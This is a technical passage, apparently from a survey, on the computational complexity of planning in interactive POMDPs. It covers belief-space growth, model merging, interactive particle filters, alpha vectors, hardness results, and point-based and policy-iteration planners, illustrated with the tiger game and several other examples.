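The three models in the table are the starting point for the next turn, when each can split again. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, study a graphical version of the I-POMDP and give an upper bound on this growth. If $i$ starts with $|M|$ models of $j$, then after $t$ turns it may have up to

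$$|M|\,\bigl(|A_j|\,|\Omega_j|\bigr)^t$$

models. With three actions and two growls, the factor is 6 per turn, so two initial models could become as many as 120,932,352 after ten turns.

The real number is usually much smaller. The factor $|A_j|$ applies only when several actions are equally good for $j$ and $i$ can't tell which one $j$ took. If each model has a single best action, two models can become at most 2,048 after ten turns of growls. Different histories may also lead to the same belief, as happened when $j$ opened the door. But Zeng and Doshi point out that if $j$ also listens for creaks, it has six possible observations, so a single model can become six in one turn.

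If $i$ starts with a continuous range of models, it can't list them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work through a case in which $i$ initially thinks every value of $j$'s belief between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If $j$ listens, a growl from the left takes its belief above 0.472 and a growl from the right takes it below 0.528. $i$'s flat probability density therefore breaks into separate pieces, with a higher piece where the two ranges overlap. Each further turn can split these pieces again, so even a simple initial belief can become complicated to store.

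### The size of the belief space

Even with a fixed, finite set of interactive states, $i$ could hold infinitely many beliefs about them. One way to measure this space is to count only the beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of 0.1. For $n$ states, there are $\binom{n+9}{10}$ of these.

With two states, such as the tiger on the left or the right, the grid has 11 points. It has 286 with the four interactive states of the example, 3,003 with the six states after one turn, and 20,030,010 with 20 states. This rapid growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. It affects a planner that prepares an action for every belief on the grid, because the planner has to visit all these points, while a single update only produces one new belief from an old one.

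In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) argue that the curse of dimensionality is more acute in I-POMDPs because beliefs can be about other beliefs. Suppose there are 20 physical states and $i$ knows everything about $j$ except $j$'s belief. If $i$ considers only beliefs for $j$ whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are $20 \times 20{,}030{,}010$, or about 400 million, interactive states. $i$ needs a probability for each of them, so even one exact update takes a lot of computation.

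A planner could use a small set of representative beliefs instead of a full grid. *Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (2025) notes that such beliefs are hard to choose well in a high-dimensional space, and that this choice strongly affects the result's accuracy. Most points on a grid are beliefs the agent will never hold, which is the main reason to sample beliefs or merge models.

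### Many agents and anonymity

Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint actions and the number of combinations of models. Storing a separate belief about each of $N$ other agents takes only about $N|S|\,|M|$ numbers, but updating those beliefs can still take a lot of computation. The next physical state may depend on every agent's action, so $i$ still has to sum over all the other agents' joint actions. If 1,000 agents each have four actions, there are about $10^{602}$ joint actions.

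In *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015) give the example of police deciding where to send two troops of riot officers among three protest sites. How a protest develops depends on how many peaceful and how many disruptive protestors turn up at each site, but not on which individuals they are. Sonu and colleagues call this frame-action anonymity, because the planner needs only the number of agents with each frame that take each action.

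If the 1,000 protestors all have the same frame, there are 167,668,501 ways to divide them among four actions. Often, most of the actions are irrelevant too. For example, the intensity of the protest at one site doesn't depend on people moving between the other two. If only the numbers of peaceful and disruptive protestors who choose that site matter, at most 501,501 combinations are left.

The police also need the probability of each combination, and they can compute it without listing the joint actions. The algorithm adds protestors one at a time and, after each addition, updates a table of the possible counts and their probabilities. The same method finds the distribution of the number of heads from 1,000 coins with different biases. With a single count to track, this takes about a million small steps, compared with $2^{1000}$ sequences of heads and tails. In general, the time is polynomial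 in the number of agents as long as only a few kinds of action matter in any one situation.

The protest problem had 27 physical states and 9 police actions, and simple finite-state controllers represented the protestors. With a horizon of three turns, the standard method took 19 seconds for two protestors and 2,480 seconds for five. The count-based method took 17 and 18 seconds for the same two cases and found policies with the same expected reward. For over 1,000 protestors, Sonu and colleagues also sampled the police's observations to limit how much plans grew with the horizon. With that sampling, the count-based method took about 4.5 hours for three turns and about 7 hours for four.

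Counting is exact when the problem has this structure. The experiments also rest on a stronger assumption, that separate beliefs about the protestors are enough. Such beliefs can't directly represent a group that coordinates, although Sonu and colleagues suggest adding a coordinating device to the models.

### Merging models that behave alike

Many models of one agent lead to the same behaviour. On the last turn of the tiger game, a $j$ with belief 0.3 and a $j$ with belief 0.6 both listen. If $i$'s rewards and observations depend on $j$ only through $j$'s actions, $i$ gains nothing by distinguishing between the two. Two models are behaviourally equivalent if their solutions prescribe the same behaviour over the remaining horizon. $i$ can keep one model from each group of equivalent models and give it the group's total probability in each physical state. Zeng and Doshi prove that this leaves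 $i$'s optimal policy unchanged.

With one turn left, equivalence reduces the continuum of beliefs to three groups, one for each action, apart from the borderline cases of 0.1 and 0.9. The three models in the table above all prescribe listening, so they fall into the same group. With more turns left there are more groups, because models with the same first action may have different later ones.

However, $i$ must solve the models to know for certain which are equivalent. If it starts with 100 models, it has to solve 100 POMDPs before it can merge any. Merging reduces the computation on later turns. Zeng and Doshi combine the solutions into a graph whose nodes are $j$'s actions and whose edges are $j$'s observations. When $i$ considers what $j$ might observe next, it follows an edge to find how $j$ would then behave. If another model already leads to that node, $i$ adds the probability to the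 existing model instead of creating a new one. $i$ therefore never generates the full set of models that the growth bound allows.

Building the graph can take a lot of computation, since the worst-case number of comparisons is proportional to $(|\Omega_j|^{T-1})^2 |M|^2$ for a horizon of $T$. With two observations, 100 models and 10 turns, this is about 2.6 billion.

To avoid solving every initial model, Zeng and Doshi also tried an approximate version. It solves a random selection of models, plus any model whose belief is more than $\epsilon$ away from every belief in the selection. It gives every other model the solution of its nearest neighbour. This usually works because models with similar beliefs tend to behave alike, but it can fail near a threshold. For example, on the last turn, a $j$ with belief 0.89 listens and a $j$ with belief 0.91 opens a door. If $\epsilon$ is 0, the method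 solves every model and is exact again.

These are their run times for the two-player tiger game, on a computer with 2 GB of memory, when $j$ doesn't model $i$:

| Horizon | Exact, no merging | Exact, with merging | Approximate merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 turns | 5.8 s | 0.47 s | 0.13 s |
| 8 turns | Out of memory | 10.5 s | 1.3 s |
| 14 turns | Out of memory | 2 h 4 min | 15 min |

Merging made it possible to solve much longer games exactly, but the time still grew about 700-fold between 8 and 14 turns. An earlier method that groups models by the similarity of their beliefs took 28 seconds for 8 turns and ran out of memory at 14, because it generates all the models before it discards any.

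Zeng and Doshi also tested a coarser grouping, which puts together all models that prescribe the same action on the current turn. The number of groups then never exceeds the number of actions $j$ has, so the tiger game needs at most six interactive states on any turn. But models in one group may prescribe different actions on later turns, and $i$ can no longer tell them apart. In one example, $i$ came to believe that $j$ might take a sequence of actions that none of the original models would produce. In the games in the table, this method took about as long as approximate merging. It saved more time when $j$ also modelled $i$, since each model then took longer to solve.

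A decade later, *Variational Auto-encoder Based Solutions to Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2024) still described managing a large set of candidate models over many time steps as intractable.

### Sampling with the interactive particle filter

Agent $i$ can also represent its belief by a sample. In a particle filter, each particle is one guess at the hidden state, and the share of particles in a state represents that state's probability. In the single-agent tiger game, the filter might start with 50 particles that place the tiger behind the left door and 50 that place it behind the right. After a growl from the left, it gives each left particle a weight of 0.85 and each right particle a weight of 0.15. It then draws 100 new particles at random in proportion to these weights, and about 85 will place the tiger behind the left door.

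In Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's interactive particle filter, each particle is an interactive state, which contains a physical state and a model of $j$. To update a particle, $i$ solves the model, draws one of $j$'s optimal actions, and then draws a new physical state. Next, $i$ makes one copy of the particle for each observation that $j$ might have received and updates $j$'s belief in each copy. The weight of a copy is the probability of $j$'s observation multiplied by the probability of $i$'s. Finally, $i$ draws a new set of the original size so that the number of particles doesn't grow every turn.

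The paper's example starts with two particles, one for each position of the tiger, and $j$'s belief is 0.5 in both. After $i$ hears a growl from the left and no creak, there are four copies. The heaviest has the tiger on the left and a $j$ that also heard a growl from the left. Its weight is $0.85 \times 0.85 \times 0.9 = 0.65$, the product of the probabilities of $j$'s growl, $i$'s growl and silence. After normalisation, the copies with the tiger on the left have a total weight of 0.85, which is correct. But if $i$ then draws only two particles, there is a 72% chance that both have the tiger on the left, which would make $i$ wrongly certain, so a useful filter needs many more particles.

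Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz compared their filter with a method that evaluates the belief at points on a regular grid. The table shows how long one belief update took with 1,000 particles or 1,000 grid points, which were similarly accurate. In the machine problem, two agents operate a machine whose condition they can't see. In the drone problem, an uncrewed aircraft searches a three-by-three grid for a target that may be trying to avoid it. The drone tests ran on a faster computer than the other two.

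| Problem | Physical states | Particle filter | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player tiger game | 2 | 0.33 s | 85 s |
| Machine maintenance | 3 | 0.93 s | 208 s |
| Drone search | 36 | 5.3 s | 436 s |

Only part of this speed-up comes from sampling $i$'s belief, because the filter also solved $j$'s models approximately, while the grid method solved them exactly. The filter stayed accurate over three turns of the tiger game. With 5,000 particles and results averaged over ten runs, the estimated density peaked in the right places after each turn.

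As the number of particles $N$ grows, the filter's belief converges to the exact one. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz derive a bound on the sampling error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many particles. The number of states doesn't affect this rate, but it does affect the size of the error for a given number of particles. Small samples were less accurate in the drone problem than in the other two, and Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz conclude that the filter doesn't fully overcome the curse of dimensionality.

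The theoretical guarantees are also weak. In the two-turn tiger game with 100 particles, the largest observed loss of expected reward was 5.61, while the bound guaranteed only a loss below about 65. With 1,000 particles, the observed loss was zero and the bound was about 42.

Sampling limits the number of models $i$ has to solve, but it doesn't make each one easier to solve. With 1,000 particles, $i$ may have to solve up to 1,000 of $j$'s decision problems for a single update. This is feasible when $j$'s problem is a small tiger game. According to *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025), I-POMDP methods based on particles or tree search have been tested only on simple games with discrete states.

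A particle filter can also lose a hypothesis permanently. *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) describes how a few particles can end up with most of the weight, especially with many dimensions or long histories. This is a particular problem for models of other agents because $j$'s frame never changes, whereas a particle with the wrong tiger position may become right later if the tiger moves. In the earlier example with patient and restless versions of $j$, the restless model has a probability of about 0.2% after 30 turns without a creak. An exact update could still raise that probability if creaks began. A filter with 100 particles would probably have no restless ones left, and no later evidence could bring them back. One remedy is to keep adding new particles that fit the latest observations.

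Despite these limits, particles remain a standard choice. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which models agents with biased beliefs, calls them the common solution when the state space is too large to compute beliefs exactly. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) feeds a weighted set of particles into a neural network whose output must not depend on the particles' order.

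Simpler models of $j$ reduce the computation each particle needs. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), an agent uses particles to estimate a few parameters of its opponent, such as its bias towards cooperating and how strongly it reciprocates. A formula then gives the opponent's probability of cooperating, so the agent doesn't have to solve a POMDP for each particle. The agent relies more on these predictions when the particles agree.

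*NestRL* avoids the explicit belief update by replacing the belief with a learned vector. It trains an agent with a finite set of fixed partner policies, and a neural network learns to compute the vector from the interaction history. During play, the agent only has to run the network, so most of the computation happens in training. The vector is likely to be less useful with a partner who behaves unlike any in the training set.

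## Planning when the model is fully known

After updating its belief, agent $i$ still has to choose an action. To do this, it needs to work out how its beliefs and rewards would develop over the rest of the horizon. This calculation may be far too long to carry out, even if $i$ already has a complete world model, a finite set of models of $j$ and a prior probability for each.

### Beliefs as states

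Every POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so nothing in this belief MDP is hidden. Each observation $o$ leads, with probability $\Pr(o \mid a,b)$, to the belief $b_{ao}$ that Bayes' rule gives. With $n$ steps left, the highest expected total reward is

$$V_n(b) = \max_a \Bigl[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V_{n-1}(b_{ao})\Bigr]$$

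where $V_0 = 0$.

In an ordinary MDP, a planner can fill in a table with one value for each state and number of remaining steps, which takes polynomial time. The belief MDP has infinitely many states, so no table can list them all. A planner could consider only the beliefs reachable from its current one, but their number can grow exponentially with the horizon, just as the number of $j$'s models can.

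### Policy trees and alpha vectors

The alternative is to plan for all beliefs at once. A policy tree is a complete plan for a fixed number of steps. It has an action at its root and one branch for each observation, and each branch leads to a smaller tree for the remaining steps.

One two-turn plan for an agent alone in the tiger game is to listen, then open the left door if the growl comes from the right, or listen again if it comes from the left. If the tiger is on the left, the plan's expected total reward is $-1 + 0.85 \times (-1) + 0.15 \times (-100) = -16.85$. If the tiger is on the right, it is $-1 + 0.15 \times (-1) + 0.85 \times 10 = 7.35$. The pair $(-16.85,\ 7.35)$ is the plan's alpha vector, which lists its expected total from each hidden state. An agent that believes the tiger is on the left with probability $b$ expects $-16.85\,b + 7.35\,(1-b)$, which is linear in $b$.

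In general, if a tree starts with action $a$ and continues with a subtree $p_o$ after observation $o$, its alpha vector is

$$\alpha(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_o O(s',a,o)\, \alpha_{p_o}(s')$$

The agent picks the tree that is best for its belief, so $V_n(b)$ is the largest value of $\sum_s \alpha(s)\,b(s)$ over all the vectors. Plotted against $b$, it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. Perez Barrenechea (2007), in *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs*, credits this result to Edward Sondik's 1971 thesis and gives the best two-turn plans for the tiger game:

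| Belief that the tiger is on the left | Best two-turn plan | Alpha vector (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Open the left door, then listen | (−101, 9) |
| 0.02 to 0.39 | Listen, then open the left door only after a growl from the right | (−16.85, 7.35) |
| 0.39 to 0.61 | Listen twice | (−2, −2) |
| 0.61 to 0.98 | Listen, then open the right door only after a growl from the left | (7.35, −16.85) |
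| Above 0.98 | Open the right door, then listen | (9, −101) |

These five lines describe the best behaviour for infinitely many beliefs. Exact value iteration builds a set of lines like this for one step, uses it to build the set for two steps, and so on.

### The curse of history

To build a tree for $n+1$ steps, the planner chooses one of $|A|$ actions for the root and then one $n$-step tree for each observation. If $\mathcal{V}_n$ is the set of vectors for $n$ steps, the number of candidates before the planner discards any is

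$$|\mathcal{V}_{n+1}| = |A|\,|\mathcal{V}_n|^{|\Omega|}$$

where $|\Omega|$ is the number of possible observations. An agent alone in the tiger game has two observations. In the two-player version it has six, because each growl comes with a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence.

| Steps | Two observations | Six observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 2,187 |
| 3 | 2,187 | $3^{43}$, about $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
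| 4 | 14,348,907 | $3^{259}$, about $4 \times 10^{123}$ |

As in the earlier count of $j$'s history-dependent policies, each exponent is the number of nodes in a complete plan. A three-step tree with six observations has $1 + 6 + 36 = 43$ nodes. The number of nodes grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of trees grows exponentially with the number of nodes, a problem known as the curse of history.

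Agent $j$ therefore makes planning harder in two ways. Each vector needs an entry for every interactive state, so 10 physical states and 1,000 models require 10,000 numbers per vector. Any evidence about $j$'s actions also adds observations, which raise the exponent. This happens even when $i$ sees $j$'s actions clearly. In *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, Hoang and Low (2013) let $i$'s plan branch on both $j$'s action and $i$'s own observation, which gives an exponent of $|A_j|\,|\Omega_i|$. With three actions and two growls, the exponent is again six.

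Planners limit the growth by pruning, or discarding every vector that isn't best for any belief. They test each vector by solving a small optimisation problem called a linear program. In the single-agent tiger game, only 5 of the 27 two-step candidates survive, so the next step produces $3 \times 5^2 = 75$ candidates instead of 2,187. *Scalable Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Multiagent Systems* (Sonu, 2015) reduces this further by using the fact that some actions bring no information. A growl heard after opening a door is useless, because the game has just placed the tiger at random. A tree that starts by opening a door therefore needs only one continuation instead of one for each possible growl, which leaves 35 candidates.

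With six observations, pruning is less effective. If ten vectors remain after one step, the next step produces 3 million candidates, and in the worst case few of them are redundant. Perez Barrenechea reported in 2007 that the literature contained exact policies only for simple problems with fewer than ten states.

### Why a better algorithm is unlikely to help in general

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid the explosive growth of value iteration. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finite-horizon planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. The problem is NP-complete if the agent gets no observations, and takes polynomial time if the agent sees the state.

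A standard way to prove PSPACE-hardness starts from a game about a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "$y$ or $z$", and is true when every clause is true. The agent sets one variable, a coin flip sets the next, and so on. Deciding whether the agent has a strategy that makes the formula true however the coins fall is PSPACE-complete.

This game becomes a POMDP if the environment secretly chooses one clause at random before play begins. The agent sees every coin flip but never learns which clause was chosen. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if that clause is true and 0 otherwise. Since any clause might have been chosen, the agent is certain to get the reward only if its strategy makes every clause true however the coins land. The tables stay small because the hidden state only has to record the chosen clause, the turn, the last coin flip and whether the clause is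 true yet.

For example, take the clauses "$y$ or $z$" and "not $y$ or not $z$", where a coin sets $y$ and the agent sets $z$. If the coin goes first, the agent can give $z$ the opposite value and always receive the reward. If the agent goes first, $y$ and $z$ are equal half the time, which makes one clause false. In those cases, the false clause is chosen half the time, so the expected reward is 0.75.

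With 30 coin flips and 100 clauses, the best policy could fall short of 1 by less than one part in 100 billion, so this proof doesn't rule out a fast algorithm with a small error. Later proofs do, as Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) describe in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. They show that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, even computing the optimal value to within a fixed constant is PSPACE-hard. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, reach a similar conclusion about finding policies guaranteed to come within a constant factor or a constant amount of the optimum. Unless some complexity classes turn out to be equal, no efficient algorithm can provide such guarantees.

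### Why computing the policy in advance may not help

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, in general, an optimal policy probably has no implementation that uses only polynomial time and memory during play, even if the agent has unlimited time to compute it beforehand. A neural network of polynomial size would be such an implementation, so training one for longer wouldn't solve the problem in the worst case.

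The formula game shows why a winning policy may not have a short description. If one always did, a formula would be winnable exactly when *some* short description works for *all* sequences of coin flips. That question has only two layers, "some" and "all", whereas the original game can alternate between them as often as it has variables. Complexity theorists expect that the extra layers can't be removed in this way. Golowich and colleagues extend the result to approximately optimal policies. Under a standard assumption about complexity classes, they show that these policies don't, in general, have descriptions even of quasipolynomial length, which grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$.

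Planning is easier, but still hard, if we consider only small policies and accept a lower reward. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) shows that finding the best small policy is complete for $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$, a class between NP and PSPACE. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is hard, because it may involve summing over an enormous number of possible histories. Golowich and colleagues note that finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard, and that this policy may perform arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

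### Unlimited horizons

If the number of steps has no limit, planning can be undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every POMDP, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for the question of whether some policy reaches a target reward, with or without discounting, in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003).

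The difficulty comes from a problem about simple machines that move at random between a few states as they read a string of letters. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine and threshold, whether some string makes the machine accept with probability above the threshold. An agent without useful observations faces the same problem, because its plan is just a string of actions.

Discounting makes undecidability less serious in practice. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and every reward is between −100 and 100, everything after the first 238 steps changes the total by less than 0.01. A planner can therefore compute the optimal value to within 0.01 by solving a finite problem, although a complete policy tree of that depth for the tiger game would have about $4 \times 10^{71}$ nodes. The undecidable cases arise because the optimal value may equal the target exactly, and then no approximation, however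 accurate, can establish how the two compare. Without discounting, even approximating the value is undecidable.

### A list of models without a prior

So far, $i$ has had a prior over $j$'s models. Suppose instead that it has only a list and wants a policy that does well whichever model is correct. Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, study this problem for a finite list of environments. Each known policy of $j$, with its memory included in the state, gives one such environment. The aim is to maximise the expected reward in the worst environment on the list:

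$$\max_{\pi} \min_{k}\, \mathbb{E}_k[\text{total reward under } \pi]$$

Here $i$ may have to randomise, which it never needs to do in a POMDP with a prior. Suppose $i$ and $j$ walk towards each other in a corridor, and $i$ gets a reward of 1 if they pass without bumping. $j$ always keeps to one side, but $i$ doesn't know which. Either fixed choice has a worst-case reward of 0, while tossing a coin guarantees an expected reward of 0.5.

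Brice and colleagues prove that this problem is still PSPACE-complete, both exactly and approximately, even though the set of randomised policies is infinite. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected rewards in the $n$ environments. By a theorem of geometry, $i$ never needs to mix more than $n$ deterministic plans to guarantee a given reward. For example, if $j$ has five candidate policies, $i$ needs to mix at most five plans.

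Each plan may still be exponentially long, but the algorithm can work through it one branch at a time and reuse its memory, as in ordinary POMDP planning. It guesses each action, keeps a separate belief for each environment and drops any environment that couldn't have produced the latest observation. When it finishes a branch, it records the branch's $n$ expected rewards and erases the actions. A standard result shows that the guessing can be eliminated.

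The proof assumes that the horizon is written in unary, so a horizon of 1,000 adds 1,000 symbols to the input instead of four digits. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis made the same assumption. Brice and colleagues know of no result on the exact complexity when the horizon is written in ordinary digits. They also present a practical algorithm that was much faster on standard test problems than the only earlier one.

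### What changes when the hidden state contains $j$

All the hardness results for POMDPs also apply to I-POMDPs, because a POMDP is an I-POMDP in which $j$ has a single model and $j$'s actions have no effect. Uncertainty about $j$ is also enough to make planning hard when $i$ can observe everything else.

The formula game shows this if the hidden clause becomes $j$'s intention. Let $j$ be an inspector that chooses a clause in advance, watches the game, remembers whether that clause has come true, and determines $i$'s reward at the end. Until then $j$ does nothing, so $i$ learns nothing about which clause $j$ chose. With 100 clauses there are only 100 models of $j$, each with two memory nodes, but planning for $i$ is as hard as in the original POMDP.

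Planning stays in PSPACE if the input lists every model of $j$ and updates never lead outside the list. The upper bounds may not carry over if the input describes the models more compactly. A short phrase such as "all five-node controllers" can stand for billions of models, so the expanded tables may be exponentially larger than the input.

These theorems show only that the worst cases are hard. The inspector is an extreme case because it reveals nothing about its intention until $i$ can no longer use the information. Golowich and colleagues make a similar point about the simpler NP-hardness proof of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in which the agent never observes anything about the hidden state. A real driver usually slows down before stopping, and planning is much faster when every observation gives some information about the hidden state. An algorithm without a worst-case guarantee may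 therefore still do well on the problems people want to solve.

### Planning at selected beliefs

One such algorithm is point-based value iteration, developed by Joelle Pineau and colleagues. It chooses a finite set $B$ of beliefs and keeps only the best vector for each. To find that vector, it takes each possible first action and picks the best continuation after each observation separately, instead of listing every combination of continuations. It then keeps the vector for the best action. The algorithm never keeps more vectors than there are beliefs in $B$, and it doesn't need linear programs for pruning.

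In the single-agent tiger game, suppose $B$ contains 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97, the beliefs an agent can hold after up to two growls. With at most five vectors per step, the planner finds the best three-turn plan from 0.5, which is worth about 2.7. If $B$ contained only 0.5, the planner would keep only the vector for listening at the first step. It would discard the vectors for opening a door, which is worthwhile only when the agent is more certain where the tiger is. Its three-turn plan would then be to listen every turn, which is worth −3.

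Good beliefs are therefore essential. Perez Barrenechea describes five ways to add them, including random choice, simulated play and searching for the belief where the possible error is largest. This last method gave the best results in earlier tests. In Perez Barrenechea's own experiments on the tiger game, it beat random choice when the initial set of beliefs was small, but the difference largely disappeared when the set was large enough.

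A planner can also check its answer against bounds that are quick to compute. Sonu describes an upper bound that assumes the agent will learn, one step late, which state it was in. This bound needs only one vector per action, whatever the horizon. Plans that ignore all observations give a lower bound. For three turns of the tiger game from a belief of 0.5, the bounds are 8 and −3. They are far apart, but a planner can discard an action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound.

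Point-based planning reduces the curse of history but not the curse of dimensionality, because an accurate result may require beliefs spread across a very large space.

### Interactive point-based value iteration

Perez Barrenechea extended the method to I-POMDPs as interactive point-based value iteration (I-PBVI), the planner mentioned earlier that limits $j$ to a few initial beliefs and those reachable from them. I-PBVI solves $j$'s models with the same point-based method and uses the predicted actions to plan for $i$.

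The experiments compared I-PBVI with the interactive particle filter, using 5 initial beliefs for $j$ and 10 for $i$. In the two-player tiger game and the machine maintenance problem, I-PBVI took less time to reach a given average reward. In a larger problem, a drone searched 16 sectors for a target while an opponent could warn the target to move. The particle filter ran out of memory when planning more than three steps ahead, but I-PBVI could plan somewhat further.

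The time comparison favours I-PBVI in one respect. I-PBVI's vectors cover all of $i$'s beliefs at once, while the particle filter plans from one initial belief, so Perez Barrenechea ran the filter separately for each of ten beliefs. An agent that knows its starting belief would need only one run.

I-PBVI keeps the number of vectors small, but each vector needs an entry for every combination of model and tiger position, so the vectors get longer as the number of models grows. If each of $j$'s six possible observations changes its belief differently, five initial beliefs can lead to 1,295 models over three turns and about 363 million over ten. Perez Barrenechea thinks this growth is probably why I-PBVI still couldn't handle long horizons. Hoang and Low found that it could plan only a few steps ahead even in their small test problems.

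### Bounded policy iteration

A planner can avoid listing the reachable beliefs by representing both agents' policies as finite-state controllers. *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs* (Sonu and Doshi, 2012) adapts a single-agent method by Pascal Poupart and Craig Boutilier. In the adapted method, each hidden state pairs a physical state with a node of $j$'s controller, and the number of these states stays the same however long the agents play.

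Each round has two stages. In the first, the planner calculates the expected total reward for each node in $i$'s controller in each hidden state. These values satisfy a system of linear equations, because a node's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the nodes that may follow. With five nodes in each controller, the tiger game has $2 \times 5 \times 5 = 50$ equations.

Then the planner tries to replace one of $i$'s nodes, using a linear program to look for a mixture of actions and next nodes with a higher value in every hidden state. If it finds one, it swaps in the new node, so the controller improves without growing. Each round improves $j$'s controller before $i$'s, since $i$ should expect $j$ to play well.

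This process can stop before it reaches the best policy, because the planner would reject a replacement that is much better in most hidden states but slightly worse in one. Sonu and Doshi sometimes add a node for a belief that $i$ could reach next, which can allow further improvements but doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. $j$'s controller has the same limitation, and if it stops improving too soon, $i$ prepares for an opponent that plays worse than the real one.

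Sonu and Doshi reported the following results for problems in which $j$ doesn't model $i$. Each cell gives the computing time and the average reward. "BPI" stands for the interactive version of bounded policy iteration.

| Problem | Physical states | I-PBVI | BPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player tiger game | 2 | 2,000 s; 5.34 | 69 s; 11.34 |
| Machine maintenance | 3 | 815 s; 4.86 | 15 s; 20.22 |
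| Drone pursuing a fugitive | 81 | No result | 7,979 s; 74.08 |
| Money laundering | 99 | No result | 1,354 s; −156.21 |

In the money-laundering problem, investigators place sensors to find illegal funds while their opponents move the money through accounts and property. The investigators have 9 actions and 11 observations, so exact value iteration over two steps could generate $9^{12}$ (about 282 billion) vectors. Bounded policy iteration produced a controller with 12 nodes, compared with 45 nodes in the controller for the drone.

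The rewards in the last two rows are expected values calculated from the controllers, while those in the first two come from simulated play. Sonu and Doshi had no optimal solutions for the larger problems, so it is unclear how far these controllers' rewards fall below the optimum. When they let $j$ model $i$ in those problems, planning took well over two hours.

Sonu later adapted the method for cases where $i$ knows its initial belief, making it concentrate on the states $i$ was likely to encounter. The adapted version produced significantly higher rewards in every test except the tiger game in which $j$ also modelled $i$.

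## Cases in which planning becomes easier

Planning was hard in the last section's inspector example because there were many possible intentions and no evidence about them. Planning gets easier if there are few possible intentions, or if the agent's observations regularly reveal something about the hidden state.

### A short list of known policies

Suppose $i$ sees the physical state and $j$'s actions, and knows that $j$ follows one of $k$ fixed policies that depend only on the current physical state. Then the only hidden fact is which policy $j$ follows, so $i$'s belief consists of $k$ probabilities that add up to 1. This belief has $k-1$ dimensions, however many physical states there are.

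A planner can round the belief to a grid and run ordinary dynamic programming over pairs of a physical state and a grid point. With probabilities in steps of 0.01, the grid has 101 points for two policies, 5,151 for three, about 4.6 million for five and about 4.3 trillion for ten. For any fixed number of policies $k$, the running time is polynomial in the number of physical states, the horizon and the required accuracy. Golowich and colleagues point out that planning is straightforward in a similar problem, where the agent sees the state but doesn't know which of two reward functions applies.

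The time is still exponential in $k$, so this doesn't contradict the inspector example, where 100 possible clauses gave $i$'s belief 99 dimensions.

A short list simplifies planning less when the physical state is hidden, or when $j$ sees things that $i$ doesn't, because $i$ then also has to track $j$'s possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with time. Schwartz and Kurniawati present a planner for this case, BAPOSGMCP, in *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments*. It uses particles, each containing a physical state, a policy for $j$, and a history of what all the agents have done and observed.

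BAPOSGMCP chooses an action by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game. Each simulation starts from a randomly drawn particle. The particle's policy and history give $j$'s next action directly, so the planner, unlike the interactive particle filter, never has to solve $j$'s decision problem. The planner records the results in a search tree of $i$'s possible actions and observations, and later simulations concentrate on the actions that have done well so far. When the simulations end, $i$ takes the action tried most often.

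The search also needs initial guidance on which actions are promising. Before play, the planner estimates how well each available policy does against each of $j$'s candidate policies. During the search, it favours actions from the policies that do well against the candidate policies that are likely under its current belief. Schwartz and Kurniawati found that mixing several policies usually worked better than relying on the one with the highest score.

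The planner was tested in four grid-world games about driving, foraging, pursuit and cooperative hunting, with four or five candidate policies in each. The largest game had four agents, about $10^{14}$ states and about $10^8$ observations. The planner can handle a game this large because it samples from a simulator instead of listing the states. With enough simulations per move (the tests used up to 1,000, or 2,000 in foraging), it matched or beat every alternative except one that knew $j$'s policy in advance. In driving and pursuit, it came close to that one too. These experimental results do not bound how far the planner may fall short in other games.

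The planner's belief in $j$'s true policy rose during play in every game except foraging, but on average it never reached certainty. In foraging, $i$ couldn't tell the four hand-written policies apart, yet it still predicted $j$'s actions fairly well, probably because the policies behaved similarly. Using more simulations sometimes made the belief less accurate. The program added new particles that fitted the latest observation, but it limited how many non-fitting particles it would reject, and large samples were more likely to hit that limit.

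### Recognising the policy and responding to it

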